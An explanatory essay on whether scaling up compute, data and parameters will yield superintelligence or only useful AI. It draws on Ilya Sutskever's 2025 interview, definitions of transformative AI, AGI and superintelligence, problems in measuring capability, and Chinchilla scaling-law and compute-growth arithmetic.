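# Useful AI and Transformative AI: Does More Scale Lead to Superintelligence?

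## The question and how large AI models are made

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have improved in large part because companies made them bigger. Each generation generally took more computing and more data to train than the one before. Some researchers expect that continuing to scale up in this way will produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every kind of mental work. Others expect a very useful technology that falls short of superintelligence until somebody discovers something new about how machines can learn.

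Ilya Sutskever took the second view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), published on November 25, 2025. His view is notable because he contributed to the GPT models, whose success persuaded the industry to build ever larger systems. He also co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the present era of AI, and co-founded OpenAI, where he was chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which intends to build a superintelligence and sells nothing in the meantime.

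### The hundredfold passage

Patel had asked what there is to scale besides data, compute (the arithmetic that goes into training or running a model) and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Sutskever answered that the years from 2012 to 2020 were an age of research, when people tinkered and hoped that something interesting would happen. Then the GPT-3 model and the scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves as it grows, convinced everyone that a known method would keep giving better results with more data, compute and parameters. That began an age of scaling, which he dated from 2020 to 2025. He said these dates were approximate, and they do seem loose, since in 2024 he had told the news agency Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling.

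Companies loved the recipe, he said, because it offered "a very low-risk way of investing your resources." Managers can be fairly sure that buying more chips and data will produce a better model, but they have no such assurance when they tell researchers to come up with something.

Sutskever then asked what people expect from increasing the scale again when it is already so big. With a hundred times more, he said, "It would be different, for sure." But of the belief that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed," he said, "I don't think that's true." He concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers."

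This is Sutskever's expert judgment, and he cited no measurement for it. He did not define "transformed" or say which quantity he was multiplying by a hundred, though he had just been talking about compute, data and network size together. His reasons were that the supply of training text is finite, that compute is already very large, and that models generalize far worse than people do, meaning that what they learn on one task carries over poorly to others. He called the last reason the most fundamental.

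Some of Sutskever's audience took him to mean that scaling was finished, and within three days he posted a clarification on X. According to *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), from the AI news site The Decoder, he wrote that scaling current technology will keep bringing improvements and that progress will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. The Decoder describes this as walking back what he had said, which seems too strong. He had already granted in the interview that a hundredfold increase would make a difference, and that much more compute helps anyone trying to build the best possible system.

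The confusion also has an older source. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, by the European think tank CFG, recounts that Sutskever had told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining, the first and best-known stage of making a model, had plateaued. CFG replied that pretraining is only one part of how companies develop AI. Overall progress can continue despite a plateau in pretraining if the other stages supply the gains, so it matters which stage a claim about "scaling" refers to.

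### What an age of research would need

Sutskever's case for research is compatible with keeping large computers. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but could not show that they worked because their computers were too small. Now that computers are large, ideas are scarce, and by his reckoning there are more companies than ideas. He also pointed out that the important discoveries took little hardware. AlexNet needed two GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The transformer, the network design that most language models use, came out of experiments on no more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he guessed would equal about two of today's.

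Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer gradually, as it proved effective at larger and larger amounts of compute, so a laboratory with fifty ideas and modest hardware may be unable to tell which of them is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but maintained that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was right. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, while Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that the larger companies spread their research over many projects and products. He has an obvious interest in the view that ideas matter more than hardware, since his company had fewer chips than its rivals.

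On July 27, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and that access to its newest machines would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement, which does not describe the research. NVIDIA is both SSI's supplier and its investor, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the idea works. But the deal does make it clearer that Sutskever also intends to scale, once he has something other than the present recipe.

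### From predicting text to doing a job

Large AI models are currently made by training a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of parameters. The network takes in text and predicts what comes next. Engineers set the parameters more or less at random and let training adjust them, rather than writing the network's abilities in by hand.

An imaginary model called Quill can illustrate the stages. Its makers want it to fix bugs in other companies' software, such as a payroll program that pays overtime at the wrong rate.

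**Pretraining** comes first and uses the most text. Quill's makers gather trillions of words from web pages, books, computer code, and forum threads in which programmers help one another. The training program feeds the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then looks up which token really came next. It works out which small change to each parameter would have made that token more probable, and shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this with other passages until it has gone through the whole collection.

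The error on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. If that probability was one half, the error is about 0.7, and if it was one in a hundred, the error is about 4.6. The pretraining loss, which scaling laws predict, is the average error over text that the model has not seen, and lower is better.

A network can learn programming by learning to predict the next token. It will predict the next line of a payroll program better if it has learned what the program calculates, and it will predict a reply in a forum better if it can find the mistake in the question. Sutskever described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text." He thinks the two main strengths of pretraining are that there is a lot of data and that nobody has to think hard about which data to choose, because all of it is used. More pretraining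 also makes a model better at everything, more or less evenly, but the supply of text is limited.

At this point Quill has learned a lot about software but is not yet very useful. If someone types in a description of the overtime fault, Quill may continue with a complaint from another customer, because forum threads often continue that way. Its makers therefore train it briefly on sample conversations in which a request gets a helpful reply.

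**Reinforcement learning** comes next. Quill gets a problem, such as a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. As Sutskever explained the usual method, the model takes perhaps thousands or hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts to reach a solution, which a grader scores. Training uses that one score for every step, making the steps of a successful attempt more likely in future and those of a failed attempt less likely. In Quill's case, the grader is a program that runs the tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and such rewards are common in mathematics and coding.

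The method uses a lot of compute for what it teaches, because the model learns nothing from an attempt until the attempt is over. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that Quill makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 repair tasks and writes 20,000 tokens in each attempt. It produces 1.28 billion tokens and receives 64,000 scores, each only a pass or fail. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would give it 1.28 billion separate corrections. Sutskever also said that long attempts use a lot of compute and each yield relatively little learning. He thought that companies might already be using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he based this on what people say on Twitter.

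Reinforcement learning also requires developers to choose what the model practises, whereas in pretraining they could simply use all the data. A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of tasks together with the software in which the model attempts them and the grader that scores it. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments. In a blog post a week after the interview, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of firms that build environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or using Excel for financial modelling. Sutskever suspects that people, without quite intending to, choose tasks that resemble the public tests on which they want their model to do well.

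**Inference compute** is the computation Quill uses after training, when customers send it work. Its parameters no longer change, but every token it writes still requires arithmetic. Quill could answer a question about the overtime fault immediately in 300 tokens. It could also write 30,000 tokens of reasoning first, in which it lists possible causes, checks each against the code, and goes back when it finds that a guess was wrong. This uses roughly a hundred times as much inference compute with the same model. Quill could also use more compute by producing fifty repairs and keeping one that passes the tests. Reinforcement learning is a large part of why long reasoning improves results, since it rewards habits of checking and backtracking that lead to correct solutions. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained this way.

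Companies must also keep paying for inference to serve their customers. Sutskever argued that much of the big companies' compute goes to inference, and that this narrows their lead over SSI in compute for research.

An **agent** is a model that works on a task in repeated steps, using software tools. Until now, Quill could only write an answer for someone else to try out. As an agent, it runs inside another program that lets it open and edit files and start the payroll software. Quill writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to Quill's input, and Quill writes the next command. After a few dozen rounds, it may have found the line that computes overtime, changed it, run the tests, corrected the change after one failed, and written a note for the customer. The customer can also run several copies of Quill at once, with one looking for the fault while another writes new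 tests. A company can therefore scale the number of copies as well.

Quill's parameters do not change while it works. What it finds out about this customer's overtime rules lasts only while it remains in the input text or in notes that the surrounding program saves. A human programmer in the same job would get better at it month by month. In a machine, that ability is called continual learning, and the process described here does not include it.

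### Where people disagree

People can accept this whole account of how models are made and still expect very different things from more of it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that more compute, steadily improving algorithms and ordinary engineering to fix models' practical limitations will produce AI that can do AI research, and soon afterwards superintelligence. Sutskever thinks the same approach will keep producing better and more useful AI, but that superintelligence requires a way of learning that current models lack. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the pace of change depends mostly on how fast people, organizations and laws adapt, and much less on how capable the models become.

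## What "useful", "transformative" and "superintelligent" mean

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and his reasons concerned what AI systems can do. He also predicted that AI would spread through the economy and that people would feel the impact "very strongly." These views are compatible because a technology can change the world without changing much itself. The shipping container, for example, reorganized world trade but has been nearly the same steel box since the 1960s. The word "transform" can refer to a change in the technology or a change in the world, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

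### Useful and transformative AI

Useful AI is the easiest of the three to recognize, because it does something people value enough to keep paying for after they have tried it. Quill, an imaginary model that fixes bugs, is useful if software companies renew their subscriptions. But people also pay for spell checkers, so we can infer little from renewals about Quill's wider effect.

The usual meaning of "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky chose such a demanding definition because he wanted to know whether AI could matter as much as the most significant developments in history.

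Karnofsky recognized that this leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. It would have to do them unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
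- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs and wages is the easiest to check. An economist could list the occupations of 2016 with their total wages, mark the ones whose tasks AI can do alone at a similar cost, and add up the wages for those occupations. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from changing as people move into new jobs. "Unaided" is a strict requirement. A model that drafts most of a lawyer's letters does not meet it if the lawyer still has to correct them.

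The conditions about scientists and wages concern what AI *could* do, while the rough definition concerns what actually happens. A system could pass the wages test in a laboratory without changing the wider economy. Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Later versions of the definition use economic growth. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky spoke of AI causing "a massive explosion in economic growth and scientific advancement," without giving a number. Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, had given one in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which defined AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that people use it wherever it is profitable. An economy growing 3% a year doubles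 in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in less than three. Such a change would show clearly in national statistics, so it would be easier to identify than a resemblance to the industrial revolution. But the statistics would arrive late, and because the definition assumes that people use AI wherever it is profitable, it is again partly a test of potential.

Some people set the bar much lower. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society." Smartphones arguably did that. Open Philanthropy published a note clarifying that it meant something extremely large, unlike most talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution." Two people who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether AI will be transformative, if one sets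 the bar at smartphones and the other at steam engines.

### AGI and superintelligence

The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* points out that "transformative" describes effects, whereas AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence describe abilities. People use the term AGI loosely. Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia's definition at the time, which was a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human being can. Taken literally, this includes the tasks that only a few brilliant people can do.

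*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar for AGI, defining it as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. The paper adds that current models already beat people at many things but are not general enough. The first AGI will therefore be superhuman at many tasks. To show that a system is an AGI in this sense, testers would need to compare it with ordinary people on a very wide range of work and look closely at where it does worst.

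The best-known definition of superintelligence, which Karnofsky also quotes, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The book defines it as a mind that far outperforms humans at mental work "in virtually all domains of interest." The definition doesn't specify which humans. A machine could far exceed the average person at everything and still be worse at physics than the best physicists. It could also outperform every individual physicist but not a laboratory that employs a thousand of them.

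Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence, which they call ASI, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and then no machine could count as beating them. A system that only matches experts on all tasks falls between their AGI and their ASI.

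Nobody can run that contest as described. Testers could give an AI system a problem that a whole research field worked on through the 2010s and see whether the system solves it faster, but the field's results would probably be in its training data. A single success would also prove little, since the definition requires superiority at nearly everything.

Behind these informal descriptions is a mathematical measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the DeepMind report's authors, published in 2007. It treats intelligence as average performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

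Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all tasks μ

Here π is the agent being tested. Each task μ is a simulated environment with a rule for giving rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. Each extra bit halves the task's weight, so a task with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. An agent cannot get a high score by excelling at chess alone, because chess is only one term in an infinite sum.

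The Legg-Hutter measure is appealing because it puts every possible agent on one continuous scale. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to get the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate the score of a person or a language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Most of the tasks in the sum would also interest no one. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the measure literally. It gives them a reason to think of AGI and superintelligence as regions on a scale, but it can't be used to place a particular system on that scale.

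They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. It should therefore be compared with a model's design and training method, scored on performance over a whole lifetime of learning, rather than with a model that has finished training.

Sutskever's idea of superintelligence is close to this. He thinks the term AGI caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI," such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then improved models at everything together, so a machine that can already do everything seemed a natural goal. He thinks this goal went too far. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI," he said, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He would instead produce "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go" and send it to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one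 that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

An employer could test for this by putting the system in an unfamiliar job and recording how much instruction it needs, and how many mistakes it makes, before it matches experienced staff. The employer would then repeat the test in unrelated jobs. On its first day the system would fail Bostrom's and DeepMind's tests, and perhaps even a test for AGI, but it might pass them later. Patel pointed out that copies of the system could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they had learned, so the model as a whole could become superintelligent even without doing any AI research.

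A company can therefore make progress towards one kind of superintelligence without getting any closer to the other. Suppose Quill's makers train it for ten thousand occupations, one at a time, with a new set of practice tasks for each. Every occupation brings Quill closer to meeting DeepMind's standard, but if the last one takes as much training as the first, Quill is no closer to meeting Sutskever's.

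### Where the notions come apart

Suppose Quill becomes as capable as an ordinary office worker, and hundreds of millions of copies are at work, each costing a dollar a day. No single copy would be superintelligent, but together they could probably do enough of the world's paid work to meet Karnofsky's wages condition. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Karnofsky, wrote that human-level machines could be enormously influential if the world had enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of them, because they would then do most of the world's thinking. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect cheap, large-scale cognitive work to be possible even if the best models stop gaining new abilities.

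It is harder to say whether those copies together make up a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues would count millions of copies as one superintelligence if the group outperforms large groups of experts. Extra copies help with work that divides easily, such as checking a million invoices, but they help less when a problem needs an idea that an ordinary worker would not have. Identical copies are also likely to miss the same things.

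An AI system might prove famous theorems, as AI did in 2026, but lose money running a small shop because it forgets to reorder stock and gives a discount to anyone who asks. Because it is far better than people in only one field, it would be neither a superintelligence nor an AGI. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason. The theorem prover could still be transformative if its field mattered enough. Karnofsky deliberately let the term "transformative AI" cover AI that speeds up a few very important areas of science but is limited elsewhere. According to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, scholars adopted the term partly because it allows for transformative effects without human-level cognition.

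The opposite case is a superintelligence that institutions barely use. Its owners might keep it in a laboratory because they do not trust it, or the law might bar it from hospitals and courts. SSI's plan to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence could lead to this for a while, although Sutskever expects the company to release the system gradually. He also said that regulation might hold back deployment, and that "the world is just really big" and different parts move at different speeds.

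One can object that people would not leave a system idle for long if it were better than any organization at nearly everything, because it would also be better at winning over customers and officials. This objection seems good, but it assumes that somebody lets the system try to win them over.

| | Limited effect on society | Effect as large as the industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Not superintelligent** | Quill fixes software for a few thousand companies | Very many cheap copies do the work of ordinary employees |
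| **Superintelligent** | A system stays in its laboratory, or the law bars it from most work | A system does most of the world's research and runs much of its industry |

### Why capability has no agreed unit

We can only say that a hundredfold increase would transform AI's capabilities if we can measure how large a change in capability is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. No measure of AI capability has equal steps. Existing measures can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

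Test scores are the simplest example. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Gains had to shrink after GPT-4, however much the models improved, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

Researchers get around this by combining many tests into an index. The usual method assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is an S-shaped function of the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. On the standard curve, a rise in this chance from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. These steps are equal because the researchers chose that curve. Another curve might fit the answers about as well and make the steps unequal.

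Even so, an index is useful for following trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found that three had sped up, apparently because of the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which used unusual programming problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

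One of the four measures was task length, which comes from the evaluation organization METR. A model's "time horizon" is the time people need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this horizon doubled every seven months in METR's older estimate, but about every three and a half months for recent models. Over a year, the older rate gives 3.3-fold growth and the recent rate about tenfold.

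How sudden such growth looks depends on the scale of the chart. If task length starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it reaches 16 hours after two years. The last six months add eight hours, which equals the entire length reached before them. A logarithmic chart gives every doubling the same height, so the same progress appears as a straight line. Epoch AI used the logarithm. Lewis points out that if the hours themselves are taken as capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason not to read the hours this way.

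Pretraining loss, the average error when a model predicts text, avoids some of these problems because its definition is fixed and models have not yet reached its limit. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a common measure for developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

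This does not mean that AI improved seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, and loss does not measure those gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) raised this as a drawback of using loss to set limits. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Anthropic's comparisons: GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876, but scored only 137.

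In 2026 the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why OpenAI's loss fell more steeply than its earlier trend while two broad capability indices stayed on theirs. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. This would also explain why the indices sped up and loss barely moved when reasoning models arrived. In either period, a respectable measure can be found to support the claim that progress is steady or the claim that it is sudden.

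The loss curve may also be less exact than it looks. OpenAI measured it on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Developers who test on different text cannot directly compare their loss figures. Even an exact curve would not show which abilities appear at which loss, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted this for OpenAI's models.

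*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones instead of a single number, and comparing models' outputs side by side. It also suggests using data on usage and on what people will pay, which arrive later but are generally more meaningful. People on both sides of the dispute could check whether a model had reached a milestone such as running a small shop at a profit for a year without help. However, milestones do not measure the distance between them, so they cannot show what fraction of the way to superintelligence a given increase in scale would cover.

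### Two questions in one

"Would scale transform AI?" combines two questions. The first, about capability, is whether more compute, data, parameters or copies would produce a system that outperforms large organizations at nearly everything, or one that can quickly learn any job. The second, about effect, is whether the systems that scaling produces would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, even if none is superintelligent.

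## What a hundredfold increase in scale would involve

The hundredfold increase that Sutskever imagined could apply to several quantities, which differ in cost and in how they affect a model.

Suppose that Quill, the imaginary bug-fixing model, has 70 billion parameters and that its makers pretrained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The pretraining compute, C, is therefore

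C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For Quill this comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

Quill's makers could multiply its training computation by a hundred by giving it a hundred times as many parameters and training it on the same text, by keeping its size and finding a hundred times as much text, or by increasing both tenfold. Extra parameters would make Quill more expensive to run, because it would need more arithmetic for every token it writes. Extra text wouldn't raise the cost of running Quill, but its makers would have to find it.

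A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute could mean 6,400 attempts at each practice task instead of 64, or 64 attempts at each of a hundred times as many tasks. The second option would probably teach Quill more, but somebody would have to create the additional tasks.

The makers could also scale up Quill's use without changing its training. With a hundred times the inference compute, Quill could reason for a hundred times as long about each fault. The makers could instead run a hundred times as many copies to work on a hundred faults at once, though no copy would be better at finding a fault.

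Unlike all of these, effective compute also increases when methods improve. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same result with a fifth of the operations, a company needs only twenty times the training compute for a hundredfold increase in effective compute.

### The scaling law

The best-known formula for what more pretraining achieves comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to their losses:

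L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the pretraining loss, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. The term A/N^0.34 is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^0.28 is the error from its limited training text. The constants A and B have fitted values of 406.4 and 410.7. E, which is 1.69, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model reliably predict which first name a stranger will sign at the end of a forum post.

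Quill has the same size and data as Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results. A hundred times the compute is enough to train a model with about ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens, since compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens.

| | Parameters | Tokens | E | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
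| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training can reduce only the part of the loss above 1.69. A hundredfold increase in compute halves that part, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and a second hundredfold increase would halve it again, to about 0.06. Equal multiples of compute therefore bring smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

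The balance between size and data matters. If Quill's makers used the whole increase for parameters, the error from data would stay at 0.163 and the loss would fall only to 1.87. An earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, favoured size much more heavily. Its advice for a tenfold increase in compute, applied twice to reach a hundredfold, gives about 30 times the parameters but only three times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that a roughly constant ratio of tokens to parameters works because the exponents for size and data are nearly equal, so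 neither error shrinks much faster than the other.

The constants are less secure than the general advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's published charts and fitted the equation again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded the exponents too much. Their version is

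L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The new fit gives losses of 1.97 and 1.89 for the same two models. The removable part of the loss falls by 56%, which is consistent with the claim that a hundredfold increase roughly halves it. But the original estimate of how much further the loss could fall does not hold under the new fit, which puts the minimum for any model at 1.82. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, already below that minimum. The two estimates of the minimum differ by about as much as the whole gain from a hundredfold increase.

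Predictions also become less reliable as the gap in compute grows, as *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found when it fitted the equation to DeepMind's smaller runs and used it to predict the larger ones. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026 than it did before, which is another reason not to expect every developer to follow one smooth curve.

### Why half the error could mean little or a lot

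The halving raises the average probability that the model assigns to the right token from about 14% (a loss of 1.94) to about 16% (a loss of 1.81). These are geometric averages, since loss is a logarithm. This small advantage multiplies with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model assigns the real text a probability about 200,000 times as high as the smaller model does.

Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows what the larger model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant. Suppose Quill learns to find faults in payroll programs, and this raises its probability for the correct token from 1% to 90% on one token in a thousand. Its average loss falls by only 0.0045. Slightly better guesses about common words could lower the loss by more without making the model more useful to customers.

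The formula's losses correspond only loosely to real models' test scores. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, the academic exam, they scored 43.9%, 60.0% and 67.6%. The drop of 0.01 from GPT-3 to Gopher came with a gain of 16 percentage points, while the larger drop from Gopher to Chinchilla came with a gain of less than eight. The comparison is rough because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different text, but a formula that also accounted for the text would still predict only loss, not test scores.

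A model that reached the minimum loss would predict writing as well as anything possibly could, which is a different standard from human ability. Reducing the remaining error might require learning to follow a long proof or run a business, or it might mostly involve trivia. People have to train the models and test them to find out.

### How long it takes

A hundredfold increase has happened before. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the most of any model it had information about. That is around 850 times as many as Chinchilla took. Another hundredfold increase would require about 5 × 10^28 operations.

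A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year takes log 100 ÷ log g years to grow a hundredfold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, which gives 3.3 years. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which gives 2.9 years. If these trends hold, the hundredfold increase that Sutskever spoke of in November 2025 will arrive in late 2028 or early 2029.

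Effective compute grows faster. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates:

- Hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar.
- Companies spend 2.5 times as much on it.
- Algorithms become 3 times as efficient.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year because each rate is uncertain. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes two years. By this estimate, effective compute grew about tenfold in the year after the interview and will reach a hundredfold increase around the end of 2027.

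The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI's newsletter collected estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its writer's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. If compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute would increase a hundredfold in between ten months and a little over two years across that range.

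Effective compute is also an awkward way to judge what Sutskever said. He contrasted scaling with research, but effective compute counts better algorithms, which come from research, as scale.

Inference can grow at a similar pace. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that capacity for the kind of work agents do grew 4.6-fold, while the raw computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the world could run about a hundred times as much agent work after three years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual decline, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in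 six years.

### Chips, power and money

Training compute has been growing faster than the things it depends on. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that new chip sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports a figure for electricity from Stanford University's AI Index.

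| | Growth per year | Years to a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5× | 2.9 |
| Total computing power of the world's AI chips | 3.3× | 3.9 |
| Computing power of the AI chips that companies sell each quarter | 2.5× | 5.0 |
| Electrical power for training | 2× | 6.6 |

Electricity use can grow more slowly than compute because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Companies also get more compute from the same power by training for longer. Epoch AI found the length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a very long run cannot fully use the better chips and methods that appear while it is under way. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects companies to reach this limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and companies don't add chips faster, compute would grow about 3.6-fold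 a year instead of fivefold, and a hundredfold increase would take over three and a half years.

The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still use only part of the total, so their compute can grow faster than the total for a while. Within a few years, their share may be so large that their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's output. If output is still growing 2.5-fold a year then, a hundredfold increase would take about five years.

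Chip factories limit how fast the supply of AI chips can grow. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) that about 15% of chip-making capacity was going to AI chips. That share can double fewer than three times before it reaches 100%, and further growth then requires better chips or new factories. Redwood expected compute growth to slow around 2029 and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

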